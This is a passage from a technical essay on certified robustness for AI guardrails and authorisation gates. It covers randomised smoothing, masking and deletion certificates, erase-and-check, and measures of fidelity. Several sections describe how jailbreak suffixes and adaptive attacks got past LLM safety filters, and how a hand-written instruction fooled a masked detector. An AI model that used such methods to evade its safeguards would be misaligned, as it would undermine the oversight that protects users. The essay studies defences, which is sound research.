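Randomised smoothing certifies observed scores up to about 0.432, while the Lipschitz test on the same gate certifies every score below 0.56. Both require the perturbation set to fit on the allowed side of the boundary, but smoothing also requires a buffer of σΦ⁻¹(τ), about 0.128. Delattre and colleagues proved that when the base gate matches the policy and has a flat boundary, a smoothing certificate requires a distance to the boundary of at least ε + σΦ⁻¹(τ).

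In this example the buffer happens to be larger than the base gate's error. The policy permits the whole perturbation set for observed scores up to 0.50, and the smoothed gate stops well short of that even though its base gate puts the boundary 0.06 too high. Certified false allows would return if the boundary were more than 0.128 too high, or if the operator kept the existing boundary but lowered σ below about 0.047, where the buffer falls under 0.06.

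### The cost of sampling

For the final result to reach 0.90, the lower bound on p(x) has to be at least Φ(1.28 + 1), or about 0.9887. If the record has categorical fields, the operator also has to divide the permitted error among several checks, because any of the record's plausible variants might be the true one. In Delattre and colleagues' experiments, a record has between 8 and 18 variants when one discrete change is possible. Their gate runs the sampling procedure for each variant and returns "allow" only if every variant passes. With eight checks and a total permitted error of 0.001, each check may use an α of 0.001/8 = 0.000125.

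If the base gate allows all n copies, the lower bound is α^(1/n). With 800 samples the bound is 0.9888, which just passes. A single refusal lowers it to 0.9857, which fails. With fewer than 794 samples, the bound is too low even if the gate allows every copy.

These numbers make the gate stricter than the theoretical limit of 0.432 suggests. At a score of 0.432, the chance that all 800 copies pass is about 0.01%. The score must fall to about 0.347 before a single check has an even chance of passing. With 10,000 samples, the check can tolerate about 75 refusals, and the score that gives an even chance rises to 0.417. With 100,000 samples, that score is 0.428.

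Most of this computation goes to the cases that pass, because an allow requires all 800 samples. The operator can stop at the first refusal, since the check can no longer succeed.

The choice of σ determines the trade-off. The table gives the figures for the running gate with ε = 0.10, τ = 0.90 and α = 0.000125.

| Noise σ | Buffer σΦ⁻¹(τ) | Highest score allowed with unlimited samples | Required lower bound on p | Fewest samples that can pass |
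|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.496 | 0.9995 | about 17,400 |
| 0.10 | 0.128 | 0.432 | 0.9887 | 794 |
| 0.20 | 0.256 | 0.304 | 0.9626 | 236 |

With less noise, the gate allows more, but a perturbation of 0.10 is then large relative to the noise, so the operator needs far more samples to rule out its effect.

The time is tolerable for a small gate. Delattre and colleagues report 10 to 132 milliseconds per decision with smoothing and 7 to 17 with the Lipschitz test. Image classifiers take much longer. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 samples per image at α = 0.001, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 110 seconds for one from ImageNet. The largest radius they could certify was about 3.8σ, because even if all 100,000 samples agree, they cannot rule out a different answer on a few noisy copies in every hundred thousand.

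In return, smoothing certifies more photographs at large radii. On 500 ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% at an ℓ2 radius of 1, with a plain accuracy of 57%. Both figures are about 15 points higher than for the largest LipNeXt model, which came seven years later. Salman and colleagues raised the certified accuracy at radius 2 from 19% to 28% without changing the proof. During training, they searched for inputs that fooled the smoothed classifier and trained the base classifier on noisy copies of them, so that its answers agreed more often under noise. On CIFAR-10, this also reduced the share of images on which certification abstained from 15.2% to 3.3% for the best models at radius 0.5. However, LipNeXt certificates are deterministic and take only one run of the network.

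### Exceptions that averaging erases

The running example has a single flat boundary, which smoothing does not move. Many rules also contain narrow exceptions. For example, a payments policy might send amounts just under a reporting limit to a reviewer because they suggest somebody has split a larger payment. Smoothing can average away such an exception even when the base gate reproduces the specification perfectly.

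Suppose a specification forbids scores in an interval of width 0.05 and allows all others, and the base gate does exactly the same. With σ = 0.10, noise centred on the interval's midpoint lands inside the interval with probability Φ(0.25) − Φ(−0.25), or about 0.20. The base gate therefore refuses the midpoint itself but allows about 80% of its noisy copies. A majority vote allows the midpoint with a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.80), or about 0.085, so the certified neighbourhood contains the whole forbidden interval.

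Everywhere else, p is even higher, so the smoothed gate allows every score. This gate makes the decisions but no longer applies the rule, even though a test of the base gate against the specification would find no errors and the certificate is correct for the smoothed gate.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, worked out when smoothing erases an interval. In one dimension with two possible answers, an interval of half-width R vanishes under a majority vote once σ exceeds R/Φ⁻¹(3/4), about 1.48R. Noise with σ = 0.10 erases any forbidden interval narrower than about 0.135. To preserve the interval of width 0.05, σ would have to stay below 0.037.

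The stricter threshold prevents this false allow because p is 0.80 at the centre of the interval, which is below 0.90 even before the shift for ε. With the shift, the gate refuses every score within about 0.24 of the centre. The specification requires a refusal only within 0.125 of the centre (half the interval's width, plus ε), so the strict gate also refuses many harmless scores.

It fails when the exception occupies a smaller share of the noise, which happens quickly as fields are added. Suppose the record has three numerical fields and the specification forbids only a cube with sides of 0.05. Noise centred on the cube stays within it on all three fields with probability 0.197³, or about 0.8%. At the centre, p is therefore about 0.992, which exceeds the required 0.9887, so the strict gate issues a certified allow for a forbidden record. Taking more samples makes this error more likely.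 A check with 800 samples passes this record about 0.2% of the time, because the estimate of p is too imprecise to certify much, while a check with 100,000 passes it almost every time.

Mohapatra and colleagues found that dimension has the same effect on balls. Under a majority vote, a ball of radius 1 vanishes at σ = 0.65 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.14 in fifty. Losing a small region puts an authorisation gate at risk when the specification forbids that region and allows its surroundings, because smoothing then turns refusals into allows. If the specification instead allows the small region and refuses its surroundings, smoothing turns allows into refusals, which takes up reviewers' time.

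The effect also appears in image classifiers. Mohapatra and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 classifier with at least 78% accuracy on each of the ten classes and smoothed it without retraining. At σ = 0.25, accuracy fell to zero on at least three quarters of the classes and was 72% on the best class. Part of this collapse occurred because the classifier had not been trained on noisy images, and not because of geometry.

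Developers usually respond by training the base classifier on noisy copies of the training examples, which reduces the imbalance but does not remove it. With this training and σ = 0.12, Mohapatra and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 67.8% on the worst class and 93.4% on the best. At σ = 1.00, the figures were 20.8% and 72.8%. Training on 10 or 25 noisy copies of each image instead of one narrowed the gap a little, but training on 50 widened it.

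Their results also show that a common summary figure, the mean certified radius of correctly classified images, can mislead readers into thinking that more noise is always better. As σ rose from 0.12 to 3.00, this mean rose from 0.34 to 1.80, but the mean over all images, counting misclassified ones as zero, peaked at 0.51 and then fell to 0.32.

Noise training carries an extra risk for gates over records, because each noisy copy usually gets the label of the original, which may no longer be correct. A noisy photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but adding noise to a risk score of 0.55 may turn it into 0.65, which the policy forbids. In the example with the forbidden interval, if the training scores are spread evenly, about 80% of the noisy copies at the interval's centre come from allowed scores and are labelled "allow". The base gate then learns to allow the interval too. Where the policy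 is executable, developers can avoid this by running it on each noisy record to get the right label.

### What the guarantee covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed gate, so the operator has to deploy that gate. An operator who samples to obtain a certificate and then acts on a single noise-free run of the base gate has no guarantee. The base gate may refuse the input that the vote certifies, as in the forbidden interval, or change its answer a tiny distance away.

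The guarantee is also statistical. At α = 0.001, up to one run in a thousand may certify an answer that does not hold, and the chance of at least one such error grows with the number of decisions. The probability comes from the random noise, not the inputs, so the bound holds for every input, including one an attacker chose, provided the attacker cannot predict the noise.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these certificates may give users a false sense of security, since a wrong answer can be certified too. If an attacker has already moved the input into a region where the gate answers wrongly, the certificate measures the distance back to the right answer. They conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator gets from the method.

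That conclusion is too strong when the operator has a separate bound on how far the input can be from the truth. If the true record lies within ε of the observed one, a certificate establishes that the smoothed gate would have given the same answer, right or wrong, for the true record. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, because an attacker who sees the certified radii can skip the perturbations that fall within them.

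The guarantee also depends on the norm. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so it naturally certifies ℓ2 balls. An attacker limited in the ℓ∞ norm can change all d components by r, which moves the input by r√d in ℓ2 distance. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore covers an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of only 0.0013 per value, about a third of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. A better choice of noise may not solve the problem. Mohapatra and colleagues cite several impossibility results from 2020 on accuracy and certification, including work by Blum and colleagues on the ℓ∞ norm in high-dimensional images.

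Cohen and colleagues partly answer the worry about dimension for the ℓ2 norm. Neighbouring pixels contain largely the same information, so a larger version of the same photograph stays recognisable under more noise per pixel, and developers can increase σ with the resolution. The fields of an authorisation record usually don't share information in this way, but there are few of them. With four numerical fields, converting an ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ only halves the certified radius.

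### Fewer samples for vision-language models

Running a large generative model tens of thousands of times per decision is impractical. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that two to three orders of magnitude fewer samples suffice, with little loss, for models that read an image and a text prompt and reply in text. That would mean between 10 and 1,000 samples instead of the usual 10,000 to 100,000.

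Savings of this kind are plausible given how the lower bound is calculated. If the base classifier gives the same answer on 90% of the noisy copies, then at α = 0.001 the certified radius is about 1.26σ with 100,000 copies and about 1.11σ with 1,000. Using a hundredth of the copies therefore reduces the radius by 12%. The loss is larger when the answers are nearly unanimous. If all copies agree, the same cut reduces the radius from 3.8σ to about 2.5σ.

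An operator with a strict threshold gains much less. The authorisation gate in the running example cannot pass with fewer than 794 samples, because it needs evidence that fewer than about 1.1% of the noisy copies are refused. Methods that stop sampling early may suit such a gate better. Seferis and colleagues mention earlier work that samples only until it can confirm or rule out one required radius, which is all a gate needs. Delattre and colleagues cite a 2025 method that needs just one noisy run, but its guarantee is weaker than one for each individual decision. It produces conformal prediction sets, lists of possible labels that contain the right one at a stated rate across inputs.

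Smoothing also has to be adapted to models that write text, because their replies are rarely identical and a vote between them would have no winner. Seferis and colleagues add noise to the image, keep the prompt fixed, and pass each reply to a second model, called an oracle. For content moderation, the oracle labels each reply harmful or harmless, and the most common label wins. The certificate covers the winning label for every change to the image within the radius. It does not cover individual replies, so a system that shows one to the user still has to check it.

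The oracle makes mistakes, so the share of replies it labels harmless, q, may differ from the true share p. If it errs with the same probability e on both kinds of reply, then

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and therefore p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e)

An operator can put the lower bound on q into this formula to get a lower bound on p. If the bound on q is 0.90 and e is 0.05, the bound on p is 0.944. The correction raises the bound because random errors move the vote closer to an even split. Seferis and colleagues also prove that the uncorrected bound is valid whenever it exceeds 0.5 and e is below 0.5, so the operator need not know e. Leaving out the correction is safer, because overestimating e would make the certified radius too large.

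Both results depend on the errors being symmetric, which is doubtful for a judge of harm. Suppose the oracle mislabels 20% of harmful replies as harmless but labels every harmless reply correctly. If only 45% of the replies are harmless, it labels 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 56% of all replies harmless. With enough samples, the procedure certifies "harmless" for a model whose replies are mostly harmful. The oracle's fidelity to the definition of harm matters here, as the gate's does elsewhere, and drawing more samples does not improve it.

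These certificates cover only changes to the image. Gaussian noise cannot be added directly to words, so methods for text use other kinds of randomness. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), for example, deletes tokens at random.

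## Certificates for classifiers of text

Gaussian smoothing suits a risk score because 0.55 plus a little noise is still a risk score. It can't be applied directly to tokens, because the number a language model gives each token is only a label, and adding 0.1 to the label of "lock" gives a number that matches no token. Developers can instead add the noise to embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but Huang and colleagues note that certificates of this kind typically fail to cover even one inserted or deleted word.

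Certificates for text therefore count changes, and there are three common ways to count them:

- The ℓ0 distance is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ.
- The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other.
- For attacks that append text to a prompt, the count is the length of the added suffix.

The choice matters even for small changes. Adding "now" before "how to pick a lock" gives an edit distance of 1. But a gate that reads only the first five words gets "now how to pick a", which differs from the original at every position.

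### Hiding the changed words

Random masking can certify a refusal against substitutions. Suppose a harmful prompt has 20 words and an attacker may replace r of them. The smoothed gate repeatedly picks four words at random, hides the other 16, and runs the base gate on what remains. It refuses the prompt if the base gate refuses most of these masked copies. The chance that a random mask hides every changed word is

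ρ = C(20 − r, 4) / C(20, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Now apply the same mask to the original prompt and to the edited one. If the mask hides every changed word, the two copies are identical and the base gate gives them the same answer. Its answers can differ only on the other masks, which make up a share 1 − ρ. If the base gate refuses a share p of the original's copies, it therefore refuses at least p − (1 − ρ) of the edited prompt's copies.

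With p = 0.98, the numbers are:

| Words changed | Chance that the mask hides them all | Guaranteed share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| 2 | 0.632 | 0.612 |
| 3 | 0.491 | 0.471 |

A majority still refuses after any two substitutions, but possibly not after three, so the certified radius is 2. If each mask left ten words visible instead of four, it would hide a single changed word only half the time. The guaranteed share would then be 0.48, too low to certify even one substitution. A majority vote can certify a substitution only if the masks hide more than half the words and the base gate can recognise a harmful request from the few that are left.

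Ordinary language models are poor at judging safety from fragments of a prompt because they learn from complete text. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to do this by training it on prompts with a random share of the words hidden. They never hide the system prompt or the chat template, which they assume an attacker cannot change. With 70% of the words visible, an attack that optimises text against the model succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the original model. Accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 96.5% to 94.1%.

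The training idea looks useful, but the certified radii are not credible. Cheng and colleagues report an average radius of 14.6 tokens with 70% of the words visible. At that setting, a mask hides a single changed word only 30% of the time, so one substitution could flip 70% of the votes. The mistake is in the theorem, which requires the leading answer's share to exceed the runner-up's by more than 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is 0.3 for a single changed word. The proof gives 2(1 − ρ) instead, which is larger by 1. The correct requirement is therefore a lead of 1.4, but no lead can exceed 1. Even the mistaken condition would allow a radius of at most 7 with the 100,000 samples they drew for each certificate. The full set of certificates took about 450 hours of GPU time.

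### Knapsack certificates

The counting argument depends only on whether two masked copies are identical. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general method that works for other kinds of noise. It treats finding the worst possible base gate as a knapsack problem. Each noisy text is an item whose weight is the probability that noise produces it from the original prompt, and whose value is the probability that noise produces it from the edited prompt. The worst base gate refuses items with a total weight of p and the lowest possible total value, so the solver packs the items with the lowest ratio of value to weight first. This is the discrete version of the argument behind the Gaussian bound, which Chen and colleagues recover as a special case.

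Suppose the noise masks each token independently with probability β, and the attacker has changed d tokens. Noisy texts that show an original token at a changed position have zero value, because the edited prompt cannot produce them. The remaining texts mask all d changed positions and have a total weight of βᵈ. Each is equally likely under both prompts. The solver packs the zero-value items first and gets p − (1 − βᵈ), which is the same as the counting bound.

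The uniform kernel, another kind of noise, replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. Either prompt can then produce any noisy text, so no item has zero value. Chen and colleagues proved that for the same p and practically any β, the certificate is at least as strong as with masking. The gain almost vanishes with a real vocabulary. At 50,257 tokens, the certified radii differed in only one of the twelve cases they calculated.

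In their main experiment, an attacker may substitute tokens anywhere in a harmful prompt but may not insert or delete any. The experiment uses 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark, with β = 0.1. A second model first tries to reconstruct each noisy prompt, and a detector then labels the result safe or unsafe. The certificate still holds because the two models together count as the base gate. A step that compared the noisy copies with each other, such as clustering them by meaning and discarding outliers, would need its own proof because the remaining copies would no longer be independent samples.

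With GPT-4o as the detector, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens under the uniform kernel and 2.00 under masking. With Llama-3-8B, the averages were 1.54 and 1.82. Each certificate used a million noisy copies, and the experiments together took about two weeks on eight GPUs.

These radii depend on a very low threshold for refusing. At β = 0.1, masking hides both of two changed tokens in only 1% of the copies. Even if the detector flags every copy of the original, it is guaranteed to flag only 1% of the copies after two changes. A majority vote at this β could not certify robustness to even one change. Chen and colleagues count a prompt as refused if the detector flags more than 0.0046% of its copies, or about one in 22,000. When they raised the threshold to 10%, the average radius fell to zero.

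They chose the threshold using a set of harmless prompts, drawing 100,000 noisy copies of each. If the detector flags none of a prompt's copies, the true rate at which it flags copies of that prompt is below 0.0046% with 99% confidence. They acknowledge that this does not measure false refusals on new prompts, because they used the same prompts to set the threshold. The low threshold would also make a live gate very slow. The operator would have to run the detector on 100,000 copies of every incoming prompt to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one flag when the true rate is 0.0046%.

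### How large a radius should be

Chen and colleagues compare their radii with a limit set by the prompt's meaning. For each prompt, they marked the smallest group of tokens whose removal leaves no harmful request. Changing the K tokens in that group can make the prompt harmless, so a gate that follows the meaning can have a radius of at most K − 1. This limit, which they call the Human Bound, averaged 2.12 tokens. By this measure, the GPT-4o detector's radius of 2.02 is almost the largest a faithful gate could have. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues marked the tokens themselves and nobody repeated the marking independently.

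A larger radius is a sign of poor fidelity once it exceeds the bound. When GPT-4o reconstructed the masked prompts and Llama-3-8B judged them, the average radius was 2.76. Some of those certificates must therefore cover prompts that, according to the annotations, are no longer harmful, and the gate provably refuses those prompts. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from context even after the critical words have changed.

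The bound also shows where the noise limits the radius. Repeating each request five times in the same prompt raised the Human Bound to 14.60, but the radius under the uniform kernel reached only 6.62 (with β = 0.25). Noise that treats all tokens alike often hides the ones that matter. The estimated maximum for any detector with this noise was 7.96, so a better solver would add little.

They also studied attacks that append text. The first ten tokens of the prompt stay fixed, the program adds 20 copies of a padding string, and noise with β = 0.25 affects everything after the first ten tokens. The Llama-3-8B detector's average radius was 6.41 under the uniform kernel. This radius counts substitutions within the noisy region and does not cover a suffix of arbitrary length. More noise gives larger radii, and at β = 1 the radius is infinite because the gate's output no longer depends on anything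 after the tenth token.

### Deleting words

Random deletion can handle insertions, which masking cannot because it keeps every word in its place. Suppose the smoothed gate deletes each word with probability q, and an attacker inserts r words into a text. With probability qʳ the gate deletes all the inserted words, and the remaining text then has the same distribution as noisy copies of the original. If the base gate refuses a share p of the original's noisy copies, it refuses at least qʳp of the edited text's copies. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.98, it still refuses a majority of copies after six insertions (0.521) but possibly not after seven (0.469). For r substitutions the lower bound is p − (1 − qʳ), as with masking, and the limit is again six.

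At a fixed deletion rate of 90%, a 20-word prompt keeps two words on average, while a long email keeps dozens. Huang and colleagues' AdaptDel method therefore deletes at least 90% of the words in any text, and more in longer texts, so that they keep about as many words as a text of average length would. For the spam data this is 23 words, so a 1,000-word email loses 97.7% of its words. The proof is harder than for a fixed rate because an insertion changes the text's length and therefore its deletion rate. The program has to check every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions within the radius. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best rate in each group.

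The table gives plain accuracy in per cent, followed by the mean certified radius in words.

| Data | No smoothing | Fixed 90% deletion | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 69.3 | 58.6; 0.75 | 57.0; 0.99 | 56.2; 0.77 |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.5 | 88.3; 2.35 | 88.0; 2.86 | 88.1; 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 98.0 | 97.8; 5.03 | 97.7; 6.25 | 96.9; 12.35 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 99.2 | 98.2; 4.94 | 97.9; 5.65 | 95.1; 10.69 |

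Each certificate has 95% confidence and took 5,000 noisy copies and about two to four seconds on one GPU. Huang and colleagues use a normal vote between the classes, unlike Chen and colleagues. Their larger radii probably come from the data. Most texts in these collections are well over a hundred words long, and a spam email usually contains many signs that it is spam, whereas a harmful request may depend on three words. None of the four collections tests a guardrail, so the radii provide little evidence of how the method would do on short prompts.

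### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check, a procedure by Kumar and colleagues, relies on a filter, which is an ordinary classifier of harmful prompts, and uses no random noise. To protect against suffixes of up to d tokens, the procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt and on every version with between 1 and d tokens erased from the end. It refuses the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

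If the filter flags a harmful prompt H and an attacker appends a suffix of at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is H, so the procedure refuses. The proof requires only that the filter flags H.

The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on unmodified harmful prompts. With Llama 2 as the filter, this rate was a little over 90% on Kumar and colleagues' benchmark. The remaining prompts have no guarantee at any suffix length, and an attacker may not need a suffix for them because the filter already misses them as written. Increasing d does not lower the certified rate, whereas a smoothing certificate weakens with each additional change.

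The filter must run more times when the limit is higher or the attacker has more choice about where to add tokens. With a limit of 20 tokens, it runs 21 times if the attacker can only append. For a 40-token prompt, it runs 611 times if the attacker can insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere, and 10,701 times if the attacker can scatter up to three tokens.

False refusals also become more common, because every shortened version gives the filter another chance to flag the prompt. Sometimes the filter is right to flag a shortened version even though the full prompt is harmless. For example, removing the last word from "How to make a bomb shelter" leaves a request the filter should flag.

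### Certifying the allow instead

An operator can instead let through only prompts whose "allow" decision is certified. When distance is symmetric, this also blocks any small edit x of a prompt H that the smoothed gate refuses, because H lies in the perturbation set around x and so an "allow" decision for x cannot be certified.

The argument holds only if the smoothed gate itself refuses H. If the gate wrongly answers "allow" for H, an edit of H can receive a valid certificate, even if the operator holds H back because no certificate was available for it. A sampled certificate can also be wrong, with the stated probability.

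ℓ0 distance is symmetric, and so is edit distance when it counts both insertions and deletions. Appending is not symmetric, because the way back from the longer prompt is to erase. Erase-and-check handles this by searching the erasures of the prompt it receives, so it is the same argument with the direction reversed.

### Text combined with images or numbers

Many systems receive text together with an image or numerical fields, and an attacker may change both. Delattre and colleagues check every discrete variant separately, which is practical for structured records because they have few variants. But with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about a million variants that differ by a single substitution.

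Masking avoids checking them one by one. Suppose the gate hides random words of the prompt and, independently, adds Gaussian noise to the image. If it refuses a share p of the noisy copies, then among the masks that hide all the changed words it refuses at least

u = (p − (1 − ρ)) / ρ

For these masks the text is the same before and after the attack, so only the image differs, and the Gaussian bound applies. An image change of length δ therefore leaves a total share of refusals of at least

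ρ · Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) − δ/σ)

For the earlier 20-word prompt with four visible words and p = 0.99, a majority still refuses for image changes up to 2.33σ if the attacker leaves the text alone. The limit falls to 1.92σ if the attacker also substitutes one word, and to 1.34σ with two. With three, ρ is below one half and no image change can be certified. The joint certificate takes one set of noisy runs, as does a certificate for the image alone.

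### Counting words and reading meaning

The main objection to all these certificates is that the number of changed words does not track meaning. Most paraphrases lie outside the perturbation set, while "how do I make a cake" is one substitution away from "how do I make a bomb". If a gate's decision on either prompt has a certified radius of 1, the gate provably makes the same decision on the other. A faithful gate must refuse the bomb prompt and allow the cake prompt, so it cannot have that certificate for either.

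Huang and colleagues accept part of this objection, describing edit distance as a syntactic surrogate for attacks that preserve meaning. In their main result, adaptive deletion increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude, but almost all of those texts must be gibberish, and the certificate may not cover an obvious rewording.

One reply is that automated attacks often add text to a harmful request and leave the request itself intact. Distance then fits the threat better, because the harmful words are still there and the added ones matter only if they make the classifier miss them. This argument supports using erase-and-check for meaningless strings, but it is weaker for readable additions. Chen and colleagues point out that a few appended words telling the model not to answer can reasonably make a harmful request benign, and a certificate that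 disregards the suffix cannot account for this change.

Another reply is to restrict the permitted edits, as earlier certificates do by allowing only substitutions from a list of synonyms. This excludes swaps like "cake" for "bomb", but Huang and colleagues note that these certificates do not cover inserted or deleted words, so they miss most paraphrases too. Other researchers look for neighbourhoods in a model's internal representations, where texts with similar meanings may lie close together.

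The objection is also weaker for long documents. Changing six words of a 230-word email seldom alters whether it is spam, so the correct verdict is usually the same throughout the certified set. For short prompts, the objection seems right. A token certificate can rule out some low-effort automated attacks on a prompt that the gate already flags, but it cannot show that the gate will flag the same request when it is reworded.

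### The evidence behind deployed guardrails

In 2026, the evidence for deployed guardrails comes from testing. For Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the main published evidence is a red-teaming exercise on an early version. Participants spent more than 3,000 estimated hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would make the guarded model answer most of a set of forbidden questions in as much detail as an unguarded one, and none found one. The evidence for an improved version consists of automated tests against new jailbreaks and measurements showing that it raised the refusal rate in production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

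Such tests cover paraphrases and readable, inventive attacks, neither of which token certificates cover. How far the results generalise depends on what the attackers could access. Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B behind a filter that rejects improbable text. The system refused all 50 harmful prompts when they optimised their attack without access to the filter, but none when they optimised it against the filter and the model together.

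Randomised gates did much better in the same tests, still refusing 62% to 88% of the prompts. Chen and colleagues do not take this as proof of robustness, because randomness makes it hard to measure during an automated search whether a change has helped. They found that a plain instruction added by hand could make their masked detector label a harmful prompt safe, even though the search had often failed to find a suffix that worked.

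## What fidelity means and how it is measured

The gate in the running example, h(x) = 0.66 − x, can allow an input that the policy forbids, even with a valid certificate. At an observed score of 0.55, the certificate covers true scores up to 0.65, but the policy forbids scores above 0.60. The same problem occurs at every observed score between 0.50 and 0.56.

This error is easy to miss because the gate and the policy disagree only on scores between 0.60 and 0.66, where the test certifies nothing. An auditor who compared every certified allow decision with the policy's verdict on the observed score would find no mistakes.

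*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) gives two assumptions under which a stable answer is also correct throughout the neighbourhood. The classifier must be right about the observed input, and the true answer must be the same for all nearby inputs. At 0.55, only the first assumption holds.

### A certified classifier that people disagree with

The second assumption can fail for images too. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. For each of 100 test digits, their program found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the test digit to resemble that image while staying within the radius. Forty people labelled the altered images. The classifier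 gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the labellers on only 63% of the images. It agreed with them on 12% of the 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand.

Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is correct. It guarantees 87% accuracy relative to the labels of the unaltered digits, but the alterations turned many of them into different digits. The 12% figure shows that a certified radius can extend well past the point where the right answer changes. It does not predict errors in ordinary use, because the researcher chose the alterations to change what people see, and a radius of 0.4 is very large.

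Training for robustness seems to make this worse. Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that robustly trained classifiers ignore changes that alter an input's true label more often than ordinary classifiers do. Tramèr and colleagues later found the same on the computer-generated images that people had relabelled. At radius 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with the new labels on 51% of the images, while one of the robust models agreed on 8%.

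A better measure of distance would be hard to construct. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with another label. They proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because a classifier that used it to copy the label of the nearest example would never be wrong. An aligned distance would also not be useful for authorisation records, because the perturbation set describes how far the record may be from the truth, and the correct verdict sometimes changes within that distance.

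Any measure of fidelity therefore has to compare the gate with the specification at every point of the neighbourhood. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, separate two risks that other researchers often give the same name. Write g(z) for the gate's decision on input z, c(z) for the specification's verdict, and B(x) for the perturbation set around x:

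- The constant-in-the-ball risk is the probability that some z in B(x) has g(z) ≠ c(x).
- The exact-in-the-ball risk is the probability that some z in B(x) has g(z) ≠ c(z).

Robust accuracy is 1 minus the constant-in-the-ball risk, so even the specification can have a robust accuracy below 1. If observed scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the running policy has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 20% when compared with itself, because a shift of at most 0.10 can change its verdict on any score between 0.50 and 0.70. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which the neighbourhood is the whole input space. A constant function then has the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk, even though the specification itself has the lowest exact-in-the-ball risk.

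Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact version for this reason. That version is stricter than an authorisation gate needs, because it also counts every needless refusal as an error. A certified allow is safe as long as the gate allows nothing the specification forbids.

### Two conditions that make a certified allow safe

One sufficient condition for a certificate to rule out unsafe inputs in the neighbourhood B(x) is that the specification allows every input in B(x) that the gate allows. The certificate establishes that the gate allows every input in B(x), so under this condition the specification allows them all too, and none is unsafe.

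The condition holds at every observed score up to 0.50. It fails at 0.55 because the gate allows 0.63, which the policy forbids. The condition's weakness is that someone has to show that it holds for every input in the neighbourhood.

The other condition concerns only the observed input, but it needs a distance. Let m(x) be the distance from x to the nearest unsafe input, or zero if x is itself unsafe. When a record has categorical fields, Delattre and colleagues take the smallest such distance over all its permitted variants. Suppose the gate's score exceeds this distance by at most η, so that h(x) ≤ m(x) + η, and suppose the gate allows x only when h(x) > ε + η. Then

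m(x) ≥ h(x) − η > (ε + η) − η = ε

and the nearest unsafe input lies outside the perturbation set.

In the running example, m(x) = 0.60 − x for scores up to 0.60. The gate's score, 0.66 − x, is 0.06 higher than this distance, so η = 0.06. The gate now certifies an allow only if 0.66 − x > 0.16, which means x < 0.50. Every certified allow is then safe under the policy, and the gate loses only the score 0.50.

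The proof doesn't use the Lipschitz constant of h. That constant matters for finding η. If h has a Lipschitz constant of 1, then η can be the highest score that h gives to any unsafe input. To see this, let u be the unsafe input nearest to x:

h(x) ≤ h(u) + ‖x − u‖ = h(u) + m(x) ≤ η + m(x)

An evaluator can search the unsafe inputs for high scores without computing any distances. If there is no nearest unsafe input, inputs arbitrarily close to the boundary give the same result. This happens in the example, where unsafe scores start just above 0.60 and h is just under 0.06 there. If a network has no Lipschitz bound, an evaluator cannot infer anything from a low score at an unsafe input about the scores around it.

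A single η for all inputs can stop a network from allowing actions that would be safe. Suppose the same network also decides on a second action with the same threshold of 0.60, and its score for that action is exactly 0.60 − x. With η = 0.06, the network stops allowing the second action at x = 0.44, although it could safely allow it up to x = 0.50. Using a separate η for each action or source avoids this.

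The larger difficulty is that η depends on the specification. If the specification is available only through examples, the evaluator can measure only the largest overestimate among those examples, and the largest overestimate across all inputs may be higher.

### Comparing the measures

Six measures are in use, and each one answers a different question:

- Accuracy at the point is the share of inputs on which the gate and the specification give the same answer.
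- The false-allow rate is the share of the gate's allows that the specification forbids at the observed input. Some researchers divide by the number of forbidden inputs instead, which gives a different figure.
- The certified false-allow rate is the share of certified allows for which the specification is violated somewhere in the perturbation set.
- Robust-safe coverage counts only the inputs that the specification calls safe over the whole perturbation set. It is the share of these that the gate certifies as allowed.
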